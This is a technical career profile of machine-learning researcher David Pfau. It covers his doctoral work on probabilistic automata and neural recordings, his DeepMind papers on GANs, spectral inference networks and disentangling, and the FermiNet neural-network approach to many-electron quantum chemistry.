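# David Pfau: scientific career from Columbia to Google DeepMind

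## Training at Columbia and early work on sequences and neural data

David Pfau is a machine-learning researcher who works as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. He is also a visiting professor in the Department of Physics at Imperial College London, where he supervises work on deep learning for computational quantum mechanics, according to his website. He is best known for FermiNet, a neural network that approximates the quantum state of the electrons in an atom or molecule.

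Pfau took his doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. According to his student biography on VideoLectures, he was enrolled in the graduate programme in Neurobiology and Behavior. He worked with one supervisor, Liam Paninski, on algorithms for recordings of neural activity, and with the other, Frank Wood, on Bayesian nonparametric models, which are statistical models whose complexity grows with the data. He also worked as a research assistant to Mike DeWeese at the University of California, Berkeley, in a post shared between the physics department and the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. In 2012, he, DeWeese and Joel Zylberberg published a paper on why nearly all natural images share the same pattern of correlations between pixels. They traced it to the spread of object sizes in a scene, not to the sharp edges where one object hides another.

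Pfau begins his dissertation, *Learning Structure in Time Series for Neuroscience and Beyond* (2015), by asking what one can learn from a stream of electrical spikes from a brain, with no prior knowledge of the biology behind it. His working definition of learning structure is finding the least complex model, within some class, that fits the data well. For a sequence, he measures complexity by how much information about the past one must keep to predict the future as well as possible.

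### The probabilistic deterministic infinite automaton

Researchers had two standard ways to predict the next symbol in a sequence. An n-gram model looks up the last few symbols and uses the frequencies of what followed them before. This is fast, but the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. A hidden Markov model assumes an unobserved state that emits symbols and changes at random. It is more expressive, but prediction has to account for every path through the states that could have produced the data.

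Pfau, Nicholas Bartlett and Wood worked with probabilistic deterministic finite automata, a class of models that lies between the two. Each automaton has a set of states and an alphabet of symbols. It is called both probabilistic and deterministic because the next symbol is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state, but that state and the symbol together determine the next state. Anyone who knows the starting state and the transition table can therefore work out the single path that a given sequence takes.

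The "even process", one of the test cases in the dissertation, can be represented by such an automaton with only two states, E and O. In state E, the process either emits 0 and stays in E or emits 1 and moves to O, each with probability one half. In state O, it must emit 1 and return to E. Every completed run of 1s therefore has even length, as in 0110011110. Predicting the next symbol requires knowing only whether the current run has odd or even length so far, which the two states record.

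A context of fixed length cannot always show whether the length of a run of 1s is odd or even. Suppose a model sees only the last three symbols, 111. If the run began with the first of these, its length is odd and the next symbol must be 1. If it began one symbol earlier, its length is even and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Given only 111, the two cases are equally probable, so the best the model can do is give 1 a probability of 3/4, when the correct value is either 1 or 1/2. A longer context makes this error rarer, but a long enough run will still fill the context.

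In practice nobody knows the number of states beforehand. The probabilistic deterministic infinite automaton, or PDIA, which the three published in 2010, places no limit on it and relies on a prior distribution that favours using the same states again:

$$\mu \sim \mathrm{PY}(\gamma, d_0, H), \qquad \phi_j \sim \mathrm{PY}(\alpha, d, \mu), \qquad \delta_{ij} \sim \phi_j$$

Here δ_ij is the state that follows state i after symbol j. It is drawn from φ_j, the distribution over next states for symbol j. All the φ_j vary around a shared distribution μ, which describes how likely each state is overall. The base distribution H supplies the state labels. PY is the Pitman-Yor process. When the discounts d and d₀ are zero, it reduces to the better-known Dirichlet process, and the whole construction becomes a hierarchical Dirichlet process.

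A single Dirichlet process illustrates the preference for reuse. After N draws, an outcome that has occurred n times occurs again with probability n/(N + α), and a new outcome occurs with probability α/(N + α). States that already have many incoming transitions therefore tend to gain more, and new states appear less and less often. Pfau and his co-authors grouped the transitions by symbol so that the latest symbol would be informative about the next state. With one common pool, a few states would have dominated regardless of context.

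The algorithm learns by random trial. It picks one transition, proposes a new destination for it, and compares the probability of the training sequence before and after the change. It accepts any improvement, and accepts a worse automaton with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. Changing one transition can alter the whole path after it, so the algorithm creates further transitions only when the training sequence uses them and deletes those it no longer uses. The model is infinite in principle, but a sequence of T symbols needs at most about T entries in the table. The final prediction is an average over many sampled automata of different sizes.

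The model's average number of states approached the true number as training data grew on artificial grammars with up to seven states, including the even process. Pfau also trained it on 100 random sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* (9,986 characters, reduced to 26 letters and the space) and 150,000 base pairs of mouse DNA, and tested it on held-out data. The results were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely symbols that would make the next one as hard to predict. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 27 on the text and 4 on the DNA.

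| Model | Text: perplexity | Text: states | DNA: perplexity | DNA: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDIA, averaged over samples | 5.13 | 365.6 | 3.72 | 64.7 |
| PDIA, single most probable automaton | 5.46 | 379 | 3.72 | 54 |
| Hidden Markov model | 7.89 | 52 | 3.76 | 19 |
| Trigram (two-symbol context) | 6.45 | 382 | 3.75 | 21 |
| 4-gram | 5.13 | 2,023 | 3.74 | 85 |
| 6-gram | 4.69 | 10,838 | 3.72 | 1,365 |
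| Sequence memoizer (unlimited context) | 4.78 | 19,358 | 3.56 | 314,166 |

On text, the PDIA clearly beat the hidden Markov model, even though Pfau had chosen the hidden Markov model's number of states on the test data, which gave that model an advantage. The PDIA matched the 4-gram model with less than a fifth of the states, but did not match n-gram models with longer contexts. Pfau's explanation was that n-gram models smooth the predictions for a rare long context with those for a shorter, more common one, whereas the states of a PDIA have no such natural ordering. He left the problem of smoothing them open. The DNA result was less impressive, since nearly every model stayed close to blind guessing. Text generated from the learned automata mixed real words and memorised phrases with inventions such as "everywheelsome". Pfau acknowledged that recurrent neural networks were already producing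 whole grammatical phrases, though after training on a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

The dissertation also includes an experiment that he did not publish elsewhere. Asaf Gal and colleagues had grown rat cortical neurons in culture, blocked their synapses and stimulated them electrically for many hours. Pfau used the data from one neuron, which had been stimulated 20 times a second for 24 hours, and recorded whether it had fired in each of 1,727,707 time bins. The neuron fired reliably for a few minutes, then intermittently, and after some hours began to fall into long silences. He trained a PDIA on the whole record and used it to generate artificial data. He did the same with generalized linear models, a standard tool in neuroscience, which predicted each response from the previous 20, 50 or 100.

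The PDIA's output matched the real neuron's power spectrum down to about 0.01 Hz and reproduced the distribution of silences except the very longest. None of the linear models reproduced the real spread of long silences. Pfau concluded that the PDIA could capture structure over nearly 1,000 time steps without any built-in knowledge of ion channels or other biology. That is a long range for so simple a model, but the result comes from one neuron, and he compared the statistics of generated data rather than testing how well the model predicted unseen responses.

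The PDIA did worse when it was used to make decisions. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues (2015) added actions and rewards to it and tested it in environments that an agent can only partly observe. They compared it with an infinite hidden Markov model with the same additions on twelve benchmark problems with between 2 and 896 underlying states. The extended PDIA often beat an older method based on stored histories, but the extended hidden Markov model beat it in every environment, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues had not expected.

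They first suspected the learning algorithm, because the hidden-state model had a much better sampler. But several alternative samplers for the PDIA gave similar results, and they acknowledged that environments an agent can influence may differ in some basic way from sequences it only observes. They also could not attribute the result entirely to benchmarks designed around hidden states, because two of the twelve came from work on history-based methods. Pfau writes on his website that some of the methods recovered the true structure of small problems but that the PDIA, "sadly," did not.

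In a second paper from 2010, *Forgetting Counts*, Bartlett, Pfau and Wood limited the memory used by the sequence memoizer, the strongest competitor in the table. The original sequence memoizer's memory use grows in proportion to the data. Their method discards stored counts as new data arrive, so memory use stays constant while predictions remain about as good.

### Recordings from many neurons

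The PDIA suits a single neuron, which either fires or does not in each time bin. But N neurons have 2^N possible observations per bin, which makes the model unwieldy. Pfau pointed out this weakness in an April 2014 talk at the Redwood Center, also titled *Learning Structure in Time Series for Neuroscience and Beyond*. For large populations, he turned to reducing the dimensionality of the data.

The premise is that a few shared influences drive much of what hundreds of neurons do. Principal component analysis is the usual way to look for them, but it ignores the fact that spikes come in whole numbers and that firing rates cannot be negative. More careful statistical models exist, though the usual ways of fitting them can get stuck in a poor solution that depends on the starting guess. In 2013 Pfau, Eftychios Pnevmatikakis and Paninski recast the task as a convex optimisation problem, one in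 which every local minimum is also a global one. They look for a table Y of underlying activity, with a row for each of n neurons and a column for each of T time bins, that minimises

$$\lambda\sqrt{nT}\,\lVert \mathcal{A}(Y)\rVert_* - \sum_t \log p(s_t \mid y_t)$$

The first term penalises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values after each neuron's average is subtracted. Penalising the number of dimensions directly would be ideal but is intractable in general, and the nuclear norm is the closest convex substitute for that number. The second term rewards activity that makes the observed spikes s_t probable. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

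In simulations with 200 neurons driven by 8 hidden dimensions, the method came closer to the true low-dimensional space than principal components did, even when the rules governing the activity changed between time periods. Its explanatory power did not drop clearly at the eighth dimension, so an experimenter could not have used the method alone to determine the number of dimensions. An extended version separated shared influences from direct connections between neurons. On a simulated network of 50 neurons, the squared correlation between true and estimated connection strengths reached 0.4, compared with at most 0.25 for a method that assumed sparse connections and ignored shared input. On recordings from monkey motor cortex, predictions were about as good as those of the standard fitting procedure and required less computation.

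All of this requires first identifying each neuron's activity, which is a separate problem in calcium imaging. Experimenters film a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium enters an active cell. The cells overlap in the images, and the glow fades much more slowly than the spike that caused it. Working with Misha Ahrens and Jeremy Freeman, Pfau wrote algorithms that automatically pick out active regions in recordings of nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. One method found more than 31,000 regions, whose quality dropped noticeably only near the end of the list.

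These experiments led, in quite a different form, to a 2016 paper in *Neuron*, with Pnevmatikakis as first author and Pfau as sixth. Its method treats the film as the product of two tables with no negative entries, one giving each neuron's footprint in the image and the other its calcium level over time. It solves for both while inferring the spikes behind the slow fluorescence, so a single procedure locates the cells, separates overlapping ones and removes noise.

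### The note on bias and variance

In 2013 Pfau also put a short proof on his website, without references or much introduction. It concerns the bias-variance decomposition, a textbook result on why predictions go wrong. Imagine training the same algorithm on many different samples of data. Its expected error splits into noise, which even a perfect model could not remove; bias, the distance between the algorithm's typical prediction and the ideal one; and variance, the scatter of individual predictions around the typical one. Textbooks usually prove this for squared error only. Pfau proved it for any Bregman divergence, a family of error measures built from a convex function F: the divergence between x and y is the gap at x between F and the straight-line approximation to F drawn at y. Squared error belongs to the family, and so, up to a term that the prediction cannot affect, does the cross-entropy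 used to train classifiers and language models. For a target Y and a prediction f_D learned from data D, with the input held fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D_F(Y \,\|\, f_D)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D_F(Y \,\|\, f^*)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{D_F(f^* \,\|\, \bar f)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D_F(\bar f \,\|\, f_D)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The ideal prediction f* is the mean of Y. The typical prediction f̄ is the point where the gradient of F equals the average of its gradients at the individual predictions. The two are calculated differently because a Bregman divergence can change when its arguments are swapped. For squared error, f̄ is the ordinary mean of the predictions, and for predicted probabilities it is a normalised geometric mean.

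Other researchers built on the note before it had a formal version. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, used it to work out ways of combining models that reduce variance without changing bias, and Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, extended it to a wider family of divergences. Some years after posting the note, when it was already widely cited, Pfau learned from Frank Nielsen that the result was not new. Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen had given essentially the same derivation in 2005, and Jakob Hansen and Tom Heskes had published a closely related one in 2000. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, added the missing references and presented the proof as a teaching aid, since he knew of no other clear, self-contained derivation.

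## Early DeepMind work on GANs and on learning the structure of data

Pfau finished his dissertation in February 2015 and was publishing from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, by October 2016. His website does not say when he joined. His papers from 2016 are mostly about how neural networks train, especially pairs of networks that learn from each other. From 2018 he returned to the theme of his dissertation, finding structure in data.

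Pfau co-authored *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016), in which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule that adjusts a network's weights during training with a rule that another network learned. The learned rules beat standard ones on the tasks used to train them and worked on new tasks with a similar structure.

### Unrolled GANs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample x came from the real data. Training adjusts the two in opposite directions on one score:

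$$\min_G \max_D \; f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Discriminator updates raise the score by separating real samples from generated ones, and generator updates lower it by making the samples harder to separate. Ideally, each generator update would use the best possible discriminator for the generator's current output. Finding that discriminator for every update would take far too much computation, so in practice training alternates between one small update to each network.

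Training the generator and discriminator in turns often causes mode collapse, in which the generator produces only one sample or a few very similar ones. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator scores best by always producing whatever the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that output, the generator switches to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

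Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, addressed this by training the generator against the discriminator as it would be after K more updates. Pfau was the third of the four authors. With θ_G and θ_D for the weights of the two networks and η for the step size, the generator's new objective is

$$f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G, \theta_D^K(\theta_G, \theta_D)\big), \qquad \theta_D^{k+1} = \theta_D^k + \eta\, \frac{\mathrm{d}f(\theta_G, \theta_D^k)}{\mathrm{d}\theta_D^k}$$

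where θ_D^0 is the discriminator's present set of weights. Setting K to zero gives an ordinary GAN, and a very large K approaches the ideal objective. The K updates are only a look ahead. Once the generator has changed, the discriminator goes back to its present weights and takes one ordinary step.

Unrolling calculates how the discriminator's K training steps would change if the generator were slightly different. Simply training the discriminator for K steps per generator step leaves this out, because it treats the resulting discriminator as fixed. If the generator starts to concentrate on one output, unrolling takes into account that the discriminator will learn to reject that output, which discourages the collapse.

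The first test used points from eight clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN moved around the ring and never covered more than one cluster at a time, while a GAN with ten unrolling steps soon spread over all eight. For a larger test, the team put a handwritten digit in each of the red, green and blue channels of an image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

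| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weak. But the team chose small networks because larger ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

They also tried a more typical GAN on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Samples looked equally good with and without unrolling. The team then searched for the input that brought each generator's output closest to a given training image. The version with ten unrolling steps came closest for 61% of the images and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%, so the ordinary GAN had lost variety even though its samples didn't show it. The main drawback of unrolling is that the computation needed for each training step grows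 in proportion to the number of unrolling steps. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps, have since largely replaced GANs in image generation. The fourth author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, helped introduce them in 2015.

### GANs as actor-critic methods

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, also has unstable pairs of models. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. In the versions closest to GANs, the actor learns only from the critic, by changing its actions to raise the critic's estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the actor may settle on poor actions and never produce the experience that would correct the critic.

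Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that a GAN is a special case of an actor-critic method. In their imagined environment, an action sets every pixel of an image. The environment shows the critic either that image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 otherwise. The actor is the generator, and the critic, which predicts the reward, acts as the discriminator. For the match to be exact, the actor must not see the real images, which it could copy, and must not learn from rounds that show one. The critic must also use the GAN's measure of error.

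In this environment the actor cannot affect the reward, because whether the image is real is random. The critic learns only that some image features correlate with reward, so it assigns them a high value. When the actor adds those features to its images, the reward does not increase, and the critic lowers its estimate for such images. This is why the actor and critic, which normally help each other, become adversaries in a GAN.

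Pfau and Vinyals hoped that researchers in the two fields would borrow each other's methods for stabilising training. Pausing one model when it gets too far ahead already worked in both fields, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Actor-critic systems also often train the critic on a store of past actions, but when Pfau and Vinyals trained a discriminator on a store of past images, the GAN failed to reproduce even simple distributions. The paper's contribution is the formal argument, and it reports no systematic experiments.

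### Spectral Inference Networks

GANs and actor-critic methods are both bilevel optimisation problems, in which the solution to one optimisation depends on the solution to another. Pfau also used bilevel optimisation in a method for finding eigenfunctions. An operator turns one function into another, and its eigenfunctions are the functions it only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue.

Eigenfunctions can reveal the layout of a set of data. In a graph that links each data point to its nearest neighbours, an operator called the graph Laplacian compares a function's value at each point with its values at the neighbours. The eigenfunctions with the lowest eigenvalues change as little as possible between neighbours. The first is constant, and the next few vary gradually across the data, so they show its broadest divisions. Laplacian Eigenmaps, a classic method, uses them as coordinates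 for the data. In quantum mechanics, the corresponding operator is the Hamiltonian, whose eigenfunctions are the states of definite energy and whose eigenvalues are the energies.

For a few thousand points, a computer can store the operator as a matrix and solve for its eigenfunctions directly. That is impossible for all possible images or all positions of many particles. The usual workaround solves the problem on a sample and then compares each new point with every point in the sample, which is slow when the sample is large. Pfau, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Inference Networks*, instead trained a neural network that takes a data point x and returns N numbers, u(x), one for each eigenfunction. Their objective is

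$$\max_{u}\; \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Pi), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_x[u(x)u(x)^T], \qquad \Pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}[k(x,x')\,u(x)u(x')^T]$$

The kernel k(x, x′) assigns a number to each pair of points and defines the operator. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Π measures how the operator acts on the network's outputs, and Σ measures the size and overlap of those outputs. Dividing by Σ prevents the network from improving its score by rescaling the outputs or learning the same function N times. Maximising the trace finds the functions with the highest eigenvalues, and minimising it finds those with the lowest.

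Neural networks normally learn from small random batches of data. The gradient from any one batch is noisy, but the noise averages out over many batches. Here it does not, because the gradient contains the inverse of Σ, and averaging the inverses of the batch estimates does not give the inverse of their average. If the true value is 1 and two batches give estimates of 0.5 and 1.5, the inverses are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1. Using more batches of the same size does not remove this bias.

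The algorithm therefore keeps running averages, over many batches, of Σ and of how Σ changes with the network's weights. It estimates only the remaining terms from the current batch, since ordinary averaging works for them. This makes training a bilevel problem, because the averages and the weWeights are updated using each other. Existing theory shows that such a pair converges if the averages adapt much faster than the weights and both step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, although Pfau and his co-authors used constant step sizes in practice. The method requires a lot of computation, with N² backward passes through the network per training step for N eigenfunctions.

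Another difficulty is that the trace stays the same when the N outputs are mixed, so maximising it gives functions that jointly contain the eigenfunctions but need not match them one by one. To separate them, the algorithm factors Σ into LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal, and rewrites the objective as the trace of Λ = L⁻¹ΠL⁻ᵀ. The i-th diagonal entry of Λ depends only on the first i outputs. The algorithm trains output i on that entry alone and keeps the entry from changing earlier outputs. The first output can then converge to the first eigenfunction, the second to the best remaining function, and so on, while all of them train at once. Multiplying the outputs by L⁻¹ at the end removes any overlap between them.

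The first test was a hydrogen atom in two dimensions, whose energies are known exactly. Pfau and his co-authors looked for the nine lowest states and deliberately used small batches of 128 points. The computed energies converged to the true values with the correction but were far from them without it. The method is closely related to variational Monte Carlo, which Pfau later used for larger quantum systems.

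They next trained a network on 200,000 frames of video showing three bouncing balls, using a kernel that favours features that change slowly from frame to frame. The first two eigenfunctions separated up from down and left from right, and later ones encoded position in finer detail. One distinguished frames with all three balls in the lower right corner from frames with one ball there and the other two far away. None of the eigenfunctions they examined seemed to encode velocity, probably because collisions change it abruptly.

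The results on Atari games are harder to judge because the team compared features by eye. For each game, they compared their network with an earlier method, by Marlos Machado and colleagues, for finding features that could serve as goals for an agent. They averaged the 100 frames that activated each feature most strongly in either direction. Nearly all of their own features picked out something recognisable, such as whether a character was present, whereas many of the earlier method's averages looked like the average of all frames. The team did not test whether the features helped an agent explore or score points.

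### GEOMANCER

Eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian describe a dataset as a whole, but they do not necessarily separate the causes of its variation. For example, photographs of an object may differ in the object's orientation and the direction of the light. Researchers call separating such factors disentangling, but they have disagreed about what counts as success. One common definition treats the factors as statistically independent variables, which cannot be identified from the data without further assumptions.

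In 2018 Irina Higgins, Pfau and colleagues proposed a definition of disentangled representations based on symmetries, meaning transformations such as rotating an object or moving a lamp. When the possible transformations form a product of groups, G = G₁ × G₂ × … × G_m, a representation is disentangled if it divides into matching parts, so that a transformation from one group changes only the corresponding part. Rotating the object and moving the lamp belong to different groups, so they can be done in either order with the same result, although the order usually matters for two rotations about different axes, which belong to the same group.

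This definition did not provide a way to find the groups. According to Pfau, the idea for a method came from analogies. When vectors represent words, adding "hand" and "leg" and subtracting "arm" gives roughly "foot". The same arithmetic fails for two rotations in three dimensions, because the answer depends on which rotation comes first. Pfau's idea was to use this ambiguity to tell factors apart. If an analogy between two kinds of change has only one answer, they belong to different factors. In a July 2024 interview on The Gradient podcast, Pfau discussed the resulting algorithm, his essay "On Slow Research", and what makes a problem attractive.

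Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) introduced GEOMANCER, the Geometric Manifold Component Estimator, in *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*. The algorithm treats the data as points on a manifold, a curved surface that can have any number of dimensions. For example, images of an object under a movable lamp form a five-dimensional manifold, with three dimensions for the object's orientation and two for the direction of the light.

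Curvature helps because carrying an arrow around a loop on a curved surface can change the arrow's direction, an effect that mathematicians call holonomy. For example, suppose a person starts on the equator with an arrow that points north. They carry it to the North Pole, down to the equator along a line of longitude 90 degrees to the east, and back along the equator to the start. Although they never turn the arrow along the way, it now points east.

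On a product of surfaces, such loops mix only directions that belong to the same factor. An arrow that represents a change of lighting may come back as a different change of lighting, but never as a rotation of the object. In 1952 Georges de Rham proved a converse, that if arrows in some set of directions at a point always return to that set after any loop, the manifold is a product, at least locally. The method needs curvature, because on a flat surface every arrow returns unchanged and the loops don't show how to divide the directions.

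Nobody can check every loop, so GEOMANCER uses an operator based on random walks over the data. It links neighbouring points, estimates the directions in which the data vary around each one, and finds the rotation Q_ij that best aligns the directions at neighbouring points i and j. The operator then acts on a table M_i of numbers at each point, which can describe a set of directions:

$$\Delta^2[M]_i = \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \left(M_i - Q_{ij}^T M_j Q_{ij}\right)$$

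Each term compares the table at one point with the table carried over from a neighbour. If the tables pick out the directions of the same factor at every point, they agree and the result is zero. The factors therefore appear among the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues close to zero. After removing some irrelevant solutions, GEOMANCER uses the gap between these eigenvalues and the rest to determine the number of factors, then sorts the directions into groups. The user must supply the total number of dimensions, but not the number of factors or the size of each.

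On artificial data, GEOMANCER correctly separated products of up to five manifolds, each a sphere or a rotation group. Earlier symmetry-based methods had handled at most two, and required data on which actions had produced the changes.

Pfau and colleagues then tried the algorithm on computer-generated images of a rabbit and a dragon, with random orientations and lighting. They gave it various descriptions of the same data and measured its error as the average angle, in radians, between the directions it found and the correct ones.

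| Data given to GEOMANCER | Rabbit | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True orientation and lighting | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| The same, with each coordinate randomly rescaled | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a random linear transformation | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Laplacian Eigenmaps, using only the true nearest neighbours | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Raw pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Features learned from pixels by a β-VAE, an existing disentangling network | 1.30 | 1.15 |
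| Chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

GEOMANCER was nearly perfect when it was given the right distances between data points, and still useful when it was given only the true neighbours. Distorting the distances ruined the result, even though the data contained the same information. Distances computed from raw pixels are not the right ones, since a small rotation can change many pixels at once, and the β-VAE did not recover the right distances either. The method therefore replaces the problem of disentangling with the problem of learning true distances from raw data, which the paper leaves open. On his website, Pfau calls symmetry-based disentangling "only half-solved".

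## Neural networks for quantum chemistry and the link with Imperial College

Pfau tested Spectral Inference Networks on the hydrogen atom, which has only one electron. Almost every atom or molecule with more electrons is too complicated to solve exactly, so physicists have to approximate. Pfau has used neural networks to make these approximations, mostly with James Spencer of DeepMind and Matthew Foulkes, a physicist at Imperial College London.

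### The many-electron problem

A wavefunction ψ assigns a positive or negative number to every possible arrangement of a system's electrons. The square of that number gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement. Wavefunctions with a definite energy E satisfy the Schrödinger equation:

$$\hat H\psi = E\psi, \qquad \hat H = -\frac12\sum_i \nabla_i^2 + \sum_{i>j}\frac{1}{|r_i-r_j|} - \sum_{i,I}\frac{Z_I}{|r_i-R_I|} + \sum_{I>J}\frac{Z_I Z_J}{|R_I-R_J|}$$

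Electron i is at position r_i, and nucleus I has charge Z_I and a fixed position R_I. The Hamiltonian has terms for the motion of the electrons, the repulsion between them, their attraction to the nuclei, and the repulsion between nuclei. The repulsion between electrons makes the equation hard to solve, because each electron's behaviour depends on all the others.

The wavefunction has too many values to list. Pfau and Spencer (2020), in *FermiNet*, an article for general readers, point out that a grid with 100 points along each dimension would have more entries for a single silicon atom than there are atoms in the universe. A common shortcut, the mean-field description, treats each electron as moving in the average field of the rest. It gets within about 0.5% of the total energy, and the energy it misses is called the correlation energy. This error is still too large for chemistry. The electrons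 in a butadiene molecule have a total energy of almost 100,000 kcal/mol, but the energies of the molecule's possible shapes differ by only about 1 kcal/mol. Chemists therefore use an error of 1 kcal/mol as their standard, called chemical accuracy.

Variational Monte Carlo, a method from the 1960s, starts from an ansatz, which is a chosen mathematical form for the wavefunction with adjustable parameters. It relies on the variational principle, that the average energy of any valid wavefunction is at least E₀, the energy of the ground state:

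$$E_0 \;\le\; \frac{\langle\psi|\hat H|\psi\rangle}{\langle\psi|\psi\rangle} = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\psi^2}\left[E_L(X)\right], \qquad E_L(X) = \frac{\hat H\psi(X)}{\psi(X)}$$

The computer draws random arrangements X with probability proportional to ψ² and averages the local energy E_L over them. It then adjusts the parameters to make arrangements with above-average local energy less likely, and repeats. The principle also lets researchers compare two ansätze without knowing the right answer, since the one with the lower energy is closer to it.

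The ansatz must also change sign whenever two electrons swap places. A determinant has this property. Let x stand for an electron's position and spin, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be two orbitals, which are functions of a single electron. Then

$$\psi(x_1,x_2) = \begin{vmatrix}\phi_1(x_1) & \phi_1(x_2)\\ \phi_2(x_1) & \phi_2(x_2)\end{vmatrix} = \phi_1(x_1)\phi_2(x_2) - \phi_1(x_2)\phi_2(x_1)$$

Swapping x₁ and x₂ exchanges the two products, which reverses the sign. If x₁ equals x₂, the products cancel and the probability is zero. Two electrons with the same spin therefore cannot be in the same place, which is the Pauli exclusion principle.

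A determinant like this, called a Slater determinant, is too simple for a real molecule because the value of φ₁ for one electron does not depend on the other's position. Conventional calculations add up many of them, often tens of thousands, and multiply the sum by a Jastrow factor, a correction that depends on the distances between particles.

### FermiNet

Pfau, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks*, made the orbitals themselves more general. Pfau and Spencer contributed equally to the paper, and the other authors were Alexander Matthews of DeepMind and Foulkes. They observed that the determinant still changes sign if every orbital depends on all the electrons. For two electrons, it becomes

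$$\phi_1(x_1;x_2)\,\phi_2(x_2;x_1) - \phi_1(x_2;x_1)\,\phi_2(x_1;x_2)$$

and swapping x₁ and x₂ again exchanges the products. With more electrons, the only extra condition is that the order of those after the semicolon makes no difference.

FermiNet's inputs are the displacement and distance from each electron to every nucleus and to every other electron. The distances matter because the wavefunction has a sharp kink wherever two particles meet, which is hard for a smooth network to reproduce from positions alone. Each electron has its own stream of numbers, which passes through four layers. At each layer, the network averages the streams of all spin-up electrons and of all spin-down electrons, and feeds both averages into every stream. Each stream also receives averages over the pairs that include its electron. These averages don't depend on the order of the electrons, so the orbitals meet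 the condition. The last layer turns the streams into orbital values and multiplies them by a factor that falls to zero far from the nuclei. The wavefunction is a weighted sum of 16 determinants of these orbitals, and the network has about 700,000 parameters.

In theory, one such determinant can represent any wavefunction that obeys the sign rule. But the proof uses functions with sudden jumps, which FermiNet cannot learn. In practice, FermiNet needed several determinants for high accuracy.

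Training requires no data beyond the positions and charges of the nuclei. The network first learns to reproduce the orbitals from a quick mean-field calculation, which gives it a stable starting point. Training then uses variational Monte Carlo to lower the calculated energy, usually with 4,096 random electron arrangements per step and 200,000 steps.

For atoms from lithium to neon, FermiNet's energies were within chemical accuracy of the exact values. For molecules, the main comparison was with CCSD(T), the most widely used form of coupled cluster. CCSD(T) starts from a mean-field solution and adds corrections for electrons that move together. It is very accurate for molecules in their stable shapes but often fails when bonds stretch or break.

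For the nitrogen molecule at its normal bond length, FermiNet recovered 99.4% of the correlation energy, leaving an error of about 2.2 kcal/mol. Coupled cluster's error was about 0.1 kcal/mol after extrapolation to an unlimited set of basis functions, the building blocks it uses to construct orbitals. Over the whole range of bond lengths, however, FermiNet's total error was significantly smaller. At the bond lengths where coupled cluster was least accurate, FermiNet was about as accurate as a specialised method whose computation grows factorially with the size of the system.

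The results were similar for a chain of ten hydrogen atoms. Coupled cluster and conventional variational Monte Carlo had large errors at medium spacings, while FermiNet matched one of the best available methods at every spacing. When the atoms were too far apart to interact, the energy per atom was within about 0.01 kcal/mol of that of a single hydrogen atom. When they were closer together, FermiNet did not reach chemical accuracy. Pfau and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take layers of about 760 units, about three times as wide as theirs.

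Accuracy also declined for larger molecules. For bicyclobutane, which has 30 electrons, FermiNet captured 97% of the correlation energy, but the missing 3% was about 20 kcal/mol. That calculation took roughly a month on 16 graphics processors (GPUs).

Later in 2020, Spencer, Pfau and colleagues rewrote the program and simplified the network, as they described in *Better, Faster Fermionic Neural Networks*. They cut the bicyclobutane calculation from 11,520 GPU hours to 1,104 and lowered the calculated energy by about 5 kcal/mol. With wider layers and twice as many determinants, FermiNet also reached chemical accuracy for phosphorus, chlorine and argon, but narrowly missed it for sulphur.

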